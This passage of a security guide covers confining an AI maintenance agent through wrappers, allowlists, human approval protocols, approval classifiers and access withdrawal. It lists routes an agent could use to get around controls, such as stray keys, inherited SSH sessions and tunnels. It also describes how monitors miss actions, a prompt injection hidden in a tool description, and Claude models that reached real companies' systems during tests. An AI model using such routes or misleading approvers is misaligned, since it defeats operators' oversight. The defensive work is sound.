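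A direct comparison would give the same agent the same maintenance jobs and accounts under both designs, then count the harmful actions, the useful actions refused and the hours spent writing rules. Until someone runs one, the case for the wrapper on the four machines rests on general security reasoning and on counts, like those above, of what each design accepts. Those counts are well established, but it remains uncertain how often an agent would misuse the larger set.

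### A decision rule

The choice depends on whether the operator can list the agent's requests in advance, and on whether everything the agent can reach is disposable. Something is disposable if the operator could delete or publish it without much regret. Publication matters because deleting a container doesn't undo a leak of customer records from it.

| | Everything in reach is disposable | Something in reach is not |
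|---|---|---|
| The operator can list the requests | whichever takes less work | wrapper |
| The operator can't list them | allowlist | split the job |

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes a similar distinction between domain-specific and general-purpose agents. An agent that handles airline bookings may need only tools for tasks like looking up tickets and issuing refunds, not internet access or the ability to run code. Command-line agents such as Claude Code need broad tools because their tasks vary widely.

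The four machines belong in the top right of the table. The bug-fixing agent belongs in the bottom left if it works on a copy of the code, and in the bottom right if it can also reach the live web servers. In the second case, neither design is good enough alone, because a wrapper would block most of the programming and an allowlist wouldn't protect the servers.

### Combining the two

The usual way to split the job is to give the agent broad rights in a disposable workspace and put a wrapper between the workspace and production. For the bug-fixing agent, a release could work like this:

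1. The agent edits and tests the code in a container that holds no credentials. It may run almost anything there.
2. It proposes the change. After a colleague has merged it, a build system outside the container tests the result and signs it.
3. The agent sends the wrapper one request, `release`, followed by the full identifier of the merged version.
4. The wrapper checks the signature and the number of releases that day. A separate account then installs the version on one web machine, and on the other two only if the first still works.

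A release needs the signature because, unlike a restart, it delivers code. Barrett and colleagues note that an attacker could take over a web server by sending a malicious configuration, even through a narrow interface. They suggest that something other than the automation should sign the configuration, so that an attacker who controls the automation can't send their own. They also suggest an independent rate limiter, because a bug in the release program is unlikely to affect it too.

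The request needs the full identifier because restrictions can get lost between systems. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential containing only the permission "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still deliver any message to anyone. A request to "release the latest version" has the same flaw, because the latest version may no longer be the one the colleague reviewed.

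The agent on the four machines could use a similar split to investigate faults. The operator copies the web logs into a disposable workspace, where the agent can search them with any tool, and the agent acts on the machines only through the wrapper. The logs may contain instructions from an attacker, but an agent that followed them could still make only the wrapper's ten requests to the machines. The workspace is disposable only if it is cut off from the rest of the network and the copies leave out customer data.

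Programmatic tool calling is another way to combine the two. An agent could write a loop that reads all four machines' statuses and restarts any web service that has stopped, and the wrapper would still check every request. Mak and colleagues recommend this approach where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue.

In all of these designs, the agent's own allowlist has to let it call the wrapper. The rule `ssh fleet@gateway *` does this, but it can also let the agent run a program on its own computer, because `ssh` accepts options after the host name and one of them does that. This can happen even though the gateway checks every request. It is harmless in a workspace where the agent may already run anything. Anywhere else, the operator should write out the ten commands in full.

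Occasionally a fault will need an operation that the wrapper doesn't offer. For such cases, Barrett and colleagues recommend emergency access that bypasses the normal controls, restricted to a few people and closely monitored. The operator should not lend this access to the agent. Barrett and colleagues also treat the use of emergency access for a particular task as a sign that the normal interface may lack something. If the operator has to log in by hand for the same job three weeks in a row, that job probably belongs in the wrapper's table or in a scheduled job.

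## Human approval for the operations that stay dangerous

If db-1 hangs completely, cycling its power may be the only way to bring it back, but that may corrupt whatever the database was writing. The wrapper refuses `cycle db-1`, so the agent can only report the fault and wait. To get the database back sooner, the operator can let the agent prepare the power cycle and have a person approve it.

Approval works well here because the operation is sometimes necessary, a mistake could do lasting damage, and the request comes up perhaps twice a year, so someone can review it carefully. If the task never needed the operation, removing it would be safer. Restarting a service does too little harm to justify waking someone, and clearing old logs happens so often that a scheduled job should do it.

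A prompt is also pointless if the answer is always no. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who reached the questions about permissions, 56.1% would never give an agent root access and 61.7% would never give it sensitive data. Prompting these people for access they would always refuse only adds a chance of clicking "yes" by mistake.

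### Proposing a change and applying it

Under Thakker's rule, an agent may propose an infrastructure change but not apply it. This builds on a review process that many companies already have. The agent edits the files that describe the infrastructure and runs a plan, which lists everything the change would create, alter or destroy. It then submits the change for review. If a person approves it, a deployment pipeline applies the change using the pipeline's credentials, not the agent's.

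A reviewer sees the whole change at once in a plan, whereas a permission prompt shows one command in the middle of other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. Users evidently read the plans, although these are for coding tasks and people may reject them because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger.

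*Faramesh* (2026) points out that the policy or the state of a cloud system may change between authorising an operation and executing it. A server that a plan would destroy might be idle on Monday but busy by Wednesday. The pipeline should therefore apply exactly the plan that the colleague read, and stop if the infrastructure has changed since.

Refusals also need to be specific. When a person rejects one command, an agent may look for another way to do the same thing, so Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between rejecting a single action and rejecting the whole approach.

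### Binding an approval to one operation

People often can't tell from a permission prompt what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

An approval can also cover more than the operator had in mind. If the agent asks "May I use db-1's controller?" and the operator agrees, the agent could switch the machine off or change what it boots from. If an approval given at 3 a.m. has no expiry time, the agent could still use it the next afternoon, when the database is working again.

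Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol that ties each approval to one operation. SUDP stands for Secret-Use Delegation Protocol. The agent proposes an operation, a person approves it, and a third program, the custodian, holds the credential and carries the operation out. For db-1, the request would contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Type | use the credential | handing over a copy of the password |
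| Target | the password for db-1's controller | using another machine's password |
| Scope | one PowerCycle reset | switching the machine off, changing accounts |
| Redeemer | the custodian | another program acting on the approval |
| Expiry | 03:20 | a power cycle the next afternoon |
| Number of uses | 1 | a second power cycle |

Suppose the agent makes the request at 03:05.

1. The agent sends the request to the custodian. The request contains no secret.
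2. The custodian adds r, a random value that works only once and expires within minutes, and sends both to the operator's phone.
3. The phone displays the request. If the operator approves, a security chip signs a fingerprint of the request and r. The same step produces a decryption key, which the phone sends to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
4. The custodian marks r as used, checks the expiry time, recomputes the fingerprint from the request it received and checks the signature.
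5. The custodian uses the key to decrypt the controller's password, sends the power cycle and returns only the result to the agent.

The fingerprint is

β = H(L ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where o is the request, H is a hash function (which turns any data into a short code that is practically impossible to match with different data), ‖ means "joined to", and L is a fixed label that keeps the signature from being valid for any other purpose. If someone changes "PowerCycle" to "ForceOff" after the operator has read the request, β changes, the signature no longer matches and the custodian refuses.

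An ordinary credential broker can use its password at any time. SUDP's custodian stores the password encrypted and needs the key that comes with an approval to decrypt it, so a thief who steals its disk can't use the password. Someone who can read the custodian's memory during the power cycle can still get the password, unless the custodian runs on hardware that protects its memory. Yu and colleagues prove the protocol's six other security properties under standard cryptographic assumptions, and their implementation adds less than a millisecond per call.

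The proofs assume that the operator's phone shows the request completely and accurately. If the agent's own chat window displayed it instead, a compromised agent could show "restart web-1" and collect the operator's signature for a different operation. An approval can also outlast the circumstances that justified it. If the operator approves at 03:10 and db-1 recovers at 03:12, the custodian may still cut the power to a working database. A short expiry reduces this risk, and the operator could add a condition to the scope, such as "only if the database still isn't answering".

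### How carefully people answer

No protocol can make the operator read the request. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 announcement. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. To measure how carefully users review requests, a test must include some that they ought to refuse.

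Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading prompts that keep turning out to be harmless. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated alternative. Even so, careful professionals could do several times better and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

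In Yan's study, too, 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

Surveys of professionals suggest similar habits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

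Many people eventually turn approval prompts off. In 80 of the 290 incident reports, the user had allowed every action in advance, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

### How many requests one person can read

The number of requests that a reviewer can read properly in a day is

n = T / t

where T is the time they can spare and t is the time one request takes. The participants in Yan's study who decided every action spent 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. For a power cycle on db-1, two minutes is more realistic, because the operator has to read the request, check the machine's status and find out whether a colleague is already working on it.

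| Requests a day | Time at 8 seconds each | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 50 | 7 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 200 | 27 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Assuming each request takes two minutes to review, a reviewer with half an hour a day can handle about 15. Even at 30 seconds each, the limit would be 60. If 200 arrive, the reviewer has nine seconds for each, and the approvals will mean very little.

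The power cycles on db-1 and a few releases a week require well under 15 approval prompts a day. A coding agent that asks about every unfamiliar command prompts more often, so its operator has to reduce the number of prompts another way, such as by running the agent in a disposable sandbox where most commands need no approval.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In Yan's study, participants who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved overreaching requests more often than participants who decided every action. Writing the rules may have made them feel already protected.

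The content of the approval request probably matters as well. Salerno and colleagues recommend making the consequences of an action clear, including whether the user can reverse it. For db-1, the request could read: "Cycle the power on db-1. Database not answering since 02:58. Last backup 02:00. Unfinished writes may be lost." A program should fill in these facts from its own checks, because an agent requesting the power cycle may describe the situation in a way that favours approval.

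### Approval by another model

Claude Code increasingly leaves approval to a model. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews actions that the standard rules don't settle. Soldani reports that, from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in this mode on every plan.

The classifier makes a quick first pass that flags anything suspicious, then a slower second pass that reasons about what was flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It doesn't see the results of tool calls either, because attackers can plant instructions there. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

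In Anthropic's first evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the repository's history. In the later test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

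This classifier judges commands without running them, so it has the same difficulty as a person looking at `python3 setup.py`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, turns off its network access and runs the command while recording what it does. A program condenses the recording into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any passwords or keys the command read. A language model then compares these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

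In one test, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also secretly deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the model blocked it. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

The team used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 shell tasks in which doing what the user asks can cause harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these has a harmless twin with the same request and command, so blocking the twin is always an error.

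| | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same agent and approving model. The approving model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto mode row doesn't show how well Anthropic's own classifier would do.

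Observing the effects mainly reduced false alarms. When the approving model was given only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with Caper, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins, and few people would keep using a system that blocks so much legitimate work.

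The 1.0% figure understates how intrusive Caper was. On SABER, it blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks, and the share of tasks completed without harm fell from 57.4% with no approval to 48.6%. Some of those blocks were surely right, but they left work unfinished.

Caper can undo only changes inside its container, so it can't try out a power cycle on db-1 or a deletion on a remote service. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox, or wait and do its damage later. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper. Wu and colleagues recommend combining Caper with human review when the stakes are high.

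### Should a person review everything?

Two US officials disagreed about human involvement at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back.

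Phogat's position has strengths. A person may know things that aren't in the request, such as that payroll is running tonight, and someone has to answer for the decision. Classifiers also miss things. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even while making auto mode the default.

But constant review works only if the reviewer keeps paying attention, and the experiments suggest that most people don't. A person who approves 200 requests a day takes on responsibility but provides little protection, and is more likely to miss a dangerous request. Rojas's approach avoids this problem, but monitoring may detect that a database was deleted only after the fact.

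The evidence favours Rojas for routine actions and Phogat for rare ones that nobody can undo. On the four machines, nobody needs to approve status reads, service restarts or the one daily power cycle on each web server. The operator must approve every power cycle on db-1. If nobody answers before the request expires, the custodian does nothing and db-1 may stay down until morning. An operator who can't accept that should put a second person on call rather than have requests approved automatically after a timeout, which would remove the protection when people are least likely to answer.

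## Closing other routes, testing the limits and withdrawing access

An agent that can log in to db-1's controller directly can power-cycle db-1 without the required approval. Wrappers, allowlists and brokers can be bypassed in the same way, so the operator has to find out what else the agent can reach.

### Routes around the wrapper

| Route | How it could bypass the wrapper | What to check from the agent's account |
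|---|---|---|
| Stray keys | An old administrator key in a backup folder opens web-1 | Search every readable file for keys and passwords |
| Reachable controller | The agent's computer can open db-1's controller login page | Try to connect to all four controllers |
| Inherited login session | The operator started the agent from a terminal that was already logged in elsewhere | List the keys, tokens and logins the agent's program can use |
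| Writable configuration | The agent can edit a script that an administrator's account runs | List every file outside the workspace that the account can change |
| Other agents | A deployment agent with a stronger account takes requests from this one | List every program that acts on the agent's messages |

Inherited sessions are easy to miss because the password isn't stored in any file the agent can read. On many computers, a program called `ssh-agent` keeps unlocked SSH keys in memory. Any program running under the same user account can normally use those keys, even if the key files are encrypted. Many cloud servers pose a similar problem because they can request credentials for their own cloud account from a fixed internal address.

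An agent that can edit configuration files can gain authority later. If it can edit the operator's shell startup file, the commands it adds run with the operator's rights the next time the operator logs in.

Routes can also combine, so the operator should trace them one step at a time:

R₀ = {the agent's account}

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ plus every account that an account in Rᵢ can log in to, give free instructions to or supply with code

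The operator repeats the second step until the set stops growing. For example, the agent may have write access to a shared folder, and a nightly backup job may run a script from that folder as root on web-1. Root on web-1 is then in the set, along with every account whose keys are stored there. Making the folder read-only for the agent removes them all from the set. The `fleet` account stays out of the set because it accepts only ten fixed requests.

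### Separate accounts, sandboxes and network limits

Running the agent under its own system account prevents it from accessing the operator's private files and key helper. It doesn't restrict the agent's network access, and the agent can still read any file that is open to all users.

A sandbox also hides files that the operator hasn't deliberately shared with it. A common mistake is to share Docker's control socket with a container so that the agent can start other containers. An agent that can use that socket can usually start a container with access to the whole host, which amounts to root access on the host.

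The safest network rule is to block all outgoing connections except the few the job needs. The maintenance agent needs to reach only the gateway's SSH port and the service that runs its model. The firewall should run outside the agent's computer, so that an agent that gains root there can't change it. The controllers should accept connections only from the broker, which protects them even if the restrictions on the agent fail.

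A forced command doesn't stop SSH from tunneling other connections, so the agent can still use the gateway to reach machines that its own computer can't. To prevent this, the agent's key for the gateway also needs the `restrict` option.

### Confining tool servers

A Model Context Protocol server that runs on the agent's computer normally has all the rights of the account that started it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) puts each server in its own container, which blocks all access by default. A manifest lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files, and the user approves specific folders or web addresses.

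In one test, a malicious server was designed to steal a private SSH key. Without a container, it read the key and sent it out. It could still read the key when only the network was blocked, but not when it was fully confined. Blocking only the network is risky because the server could return the key to the agent in a tool result, and the agent might have another way to send it out.

Bühler and colleagues also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. The container stopped attacks that changed a server's destination address or needed files outside its permissions. It couldn't stop misuse of permitted access. One server offered a clock tool with instructions in its description for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. The clock needed no extra access, and the transfer tool was allowed to make transfers.

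The confinement added up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a millisecond per operation on average.

Writing the manifests takes more effort, so the team had language models draft them for 296 popular servers. The abstract reports 80.9% accuracy, but this is based on only 21 clear verdicts, because most of the 96 projects the team contacted never replied. A comparison with handwritten manifests for 48 servers is more informative. The drafts matched on 787 of 816 entries, and 23 of the 29 differences were missing permissions, which may stop a server from working but don't give it extra access.

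The network control has two gaps. AgentBound installs the server's package before it restricts network access, so malicious code that runs during installation could still connect to other sites. It also filters by IP address, so allowing one website can also allow others that share its address.

### Evaluations that had internet access by mistake

Operators can be wrong about which limits are in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew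 this. In two of the four runs that affected one company, the model wrongly concluded that the company was an intended part of the exercise.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that the earliest cases dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. It had started checking after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

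The models' task in the exercises was to break into systems, so the incidents aren't evidence of how often a maintenance agent would do this. They do show that telling a model it has no internet access doesn't restrict its network connection. Attempting one connection from inside each test machine would probably have exposed the mistake months earlier.

In OpenAI's incident, the models escaped through a different weakness, an unknown flaw in a package cache (a server that stores copies of software packages), according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. Coding agents often need such a cache, so operators have to treat every permitted destination as part of the barrier and keep it updated. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told SC Media that teams should block outgoing connections by default and log every attempt.

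### An acceptance test for the four machines

The operator should run the test from the agent's own computer and account, since a test from the operator's laptop would check the wrong permissions. Three verbs and four machines make 12 requests:

| | web-1 | web-2 | web-3 | db-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `status` | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| `restart` | accept | accept | accept | refuse |
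| `cycle` | accept | accept | accept | refuse |

If the refusal of `cycle db-1` didn't work, testing it would cut the database's power. So the operator should first replace the three programs behind the wrapper with harmless ones that only record which machine they would have acted on. These practice runs still use up the day's allowed power cycles, so root has to delete the dated files afterwards. Once all 12 requests give the right result, the operator restores the real programs and runs the ten permitted requests during planned maintenance.

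The next tests cover malformed requests, limits and other routes. Those that send a `cycle` or `restart` request also belong in the practice stage.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Log in to the gateway without a command | no shell |
| `cycle`, `cycle web-9`, `cycle web-2 web-3` | all refused |
| `restart web-1; id` | refused |
| `cycle web-2` twice on one day | the second refused |
| 20 copies of `cycle web-3` at the same moment | one accepted |
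| Copy a file to the gateway | refused |
| Open a tunnel through the gateway | refused |
| Connect directly to each controller | no connection |
| Log in directly to the web machines and db-1 | refused |
| Connect to an outside website over IPv4 and IPv6 | no connection |

The last test covers both IPv4 and IPv6 because a firewall can have separate rules for each, and people sometimes set up rules for only one.

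Each "no connection" result needs a matching test that should succeed. If the agent can't reach db-1's controller, the operator should check that the broker can, because an unplugged controller would also give a "no connection" result.

The 12 requests cover every combination of known verb and machine. There is no limit to the number of possible malformed requests, so the operator can test only examples of them. For the rest, the operator relies on the wrapper's fixed table.

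### Why 300 clean trials prove little

An agent's behaviour has no such table to check, so testers have to sample it. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without a violation. The highest violation rate p that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. In other words, an agent that broke the rules in 1% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials. Showing that the rate is below one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 of them.

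Anthropic's incidents show how easily a sample can miss a rare problem. SC Media reports that six of the 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access. A random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of them.

Trials also often depend on one another. Repeating one prompt 300 times reveals little about other prompts, and an attacker can search for one that works. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that if a model-based monitor refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%.

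Sampling is still the right way to find out whether the agent does its job well, for example whether it restarts the service before it cycles the power. The operator shouldn't use sampling to decide whether to trust the agent with an administrator's password.

### Assuming that the injection succeeds

A defence can pass a test just because the model ignored the attack. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard attack from the AgentDojo benchmark failed against the agent even with no defence, so a useless defence would have had a perfect score on that test. A different attack might succeed, or a different model might fall for the same one.

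Testers learn more by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent and measuring what the agent can still do. On the four machines, a tester uses the agent's account and keys to try to cause as much harm as possible. If the controls work, the tester can only read statuses, restart three services up to any daily cap, cut power to each web machine once a day and send the operator false reports or misleading approval requests. If the operator can't accept one of these actions, the permissions have to change, however well the agent usually behaves.

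Ajar applies the same idea to defences that check tool calls. It takes 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, replays the correct steps and checks at various points whether the defence would allow other calls. In one task, the user wants the agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. Ajar also tests the same update with a wrong amount, a change that would send another payment to an attacker, and a balance check that the task doesn't need. No agent runs during the test, so a cautious model can't make a loose defence look strict.

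The main score is the harm-weighted share of unneeded calls that the defence allows:

leakage = Σ w(c) over unneeded calls allowed ÷ Σ w(c) over all unneeded calls offered

The weight w(c) is 1 for calls such as a harmless read, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. A second score, sufficiency, is the average share of a task's required calls that the defence allows.

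The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the defence's decisions. Permission Assistant checks each call against the user's request, while CaMeL tracks where each value in a call came from. The last two rows show allowlists, included for reference. One names tools but not their arguments, and Sharma and colleagues wrote the other from the correct answers.

| Defence | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
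|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | −3.4 points |
| Tool names only | 35.5% | 100% | not measured |
| Exact arguments | 0.2% | 91% | not measured |

Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, but agents completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. The list of tool names had high leakage, which should concern operators whose rules can't restrict arguments. Auto mode's leakage was nearly as high, partly because it is designed to block destructive or irreversible actions, not every unnecessary call.

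The ranking of the first four defences is unreliable because their margins of error overlap, and AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% over three runs with identical input. Progent's policy tightens as a task proceeds, and its leakage was only 3.4% when Sharma and colleagues counted every point at which they offered a call. They also assigned 73% of the labels by their own rules, without confirmation from AgentDojo's checks. One of them co-wrote AC4A, but AC4A's poor result for completed tasks suggests the test didn't favour it.

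### Refusals, delay and user effort

Small refusal rates compound in tasks with several steps. If a defence allows each required call 90% of the time and a task needs five such calls, the chance that all five are allowed is 0.9^5, or about 59%, assuming the refusals are independent. This helps explain how AC4A could allow most of the required calls and still make agents fail many tasks.

Defences also refuse reasonable but inessential calls, such as reading the same two documents in a different order. In a test of this, CaMeL refused 41.5% of the permitted calls and Permission Assistant refused 8.8%. An agent can often work around such refusals, but this takes time.

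Ajar didn't measure how much delay or expense the defences add. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording both, along with how often the system interrupts the user. For the four machines, the operator can replay last year's faults and record the number of useful requests refused, the time from fault to repair (including any wait for approval), and the minutes of human attention required.

### What the log must record

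Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace each important action to a human, check it against what that human delegated and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. The entries below adapt their description of a tool call to one power cycle and add the result:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who delegated the action, and to whom | the operator, to the maintenance agent |
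| Operation | `cycle` |
| Target | web-2 |
| Arguments | reset type PowerCycle |
| Permission used | one cycle per machine per day, policy version 14 |
| Time and session | 03:10:02, session 8841 |
| What prompted it | two failed status reads, log entries 5120 and 5121 |
| Result | succeeded, failed or unknown |

The wrapper's log records the operation, target, time and result, but not who delegated the action or what prompted it. The wrapper also writes an entry only when a request finishes, so if the gateway crashes during a power cycle, the log has no entry for that request. The wrapper should write one entry before it acts and another with the result, and give both the same number.

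The gateway should send its log to a separate machine where neither the agent nor `fleet` can change it. The log should include blocked connections as well as refused requests, and someone has to read it or at least receive alerts about unusual entries.

### Withdrawing access

Deleting the agent's key from the gateway blocks new logins but doesn't close an SSH connection that is already open. To withdraw access completely, the operator should:

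1. Remove the key and end any sessions that are still running under `fleet`.
2. Disable the agent's access to the broker and cancel any approvals still waiting with the custodian.
3. Stop the agent and any other agents it has given work to.
4. Replace the controller passwords and the `restarter` key if someone may have copied them.
5. Try the old key again and confirm that the gateway refuses it.

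The operator should also look for other grants of the same access. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent grant remains. If two colleagues have authorised the same agent, withdrawing one person's permission may leave its access unchanged.

None of these steps cancels a request that another system has already received. Suppose the agent asks for a power cycle on web-2, the broker sends the request to the controller, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The operator then removes the key. The agent can't send the request again, but nobody knows whether the power cycle happened. To find out, the operator has to check when web-2 last started or read the controller's event log.

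What the operator can do about an unanswered request depends on the service that received it:

| What the service can do | How this helps |
|---|---|
| Cancel a waiting request | may prevent an action that hasn't started |
| Recognise a repeated request | makes an authorised retry safe, but may not reveal whether the original ran |
| Report a request's status | can settle whether it ran |

Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and counting it against the limit until the outcome is known. On the gateway, the dated file does this by marking the day's power cycle as used even if no reply came. For a purchase, releasing the allowance too early could lead to a second order, but never releasing it could block useful work.

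Request numbers don't fully solve this problem, because an agent may change its plan after a timeout instead of repeating the request. If it asked for one large server and got no reply, it might ask for two small ones, and the service would treat this as a new order. The program that enforces the limit therefore has to hold back all related requests until someone finds out what happened to the original one.

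Withdrawing access to data only prevents future reads. The agent's workspace may still contain copies, which the operator has to find and delete, and nobody can recall a file that the agent has already sent to someone else.

### Review and expiry

Access should expire unless someone renews it. Short-lived tokens already expire, but the permission to obtain new ones needs an end date too. For an SSH key, the operator can add `expiry-time="20270228"` to its line in `authorized_keys`, and the server will refuse new logins with that key from 28 February 2027. A named person should get a reminder a week earlier so that the maintenance agent doesn't stop working unexpectedly.

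Every three months, whoever renews the key should check whether the job still exists, which of the ten operations the agent used and which requests the wrapper kept refusing. The job may still need an unused operation for rare faults. The same person should also trace the agent's possible routes again, because a new shared folder or deployment agent can open one without any change to the wrapper.

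The operator should run the full acceptance test after any change to the wrapper, the accounts, the network or the machines. Some parts of the test, such as asking for the status of a machine that doesn't exist or trying to open a controller's login page, can run every night because they do no harm even if a limit has failed. If the login page opens, the operator should suspend the agent's access until someone has closed the route.
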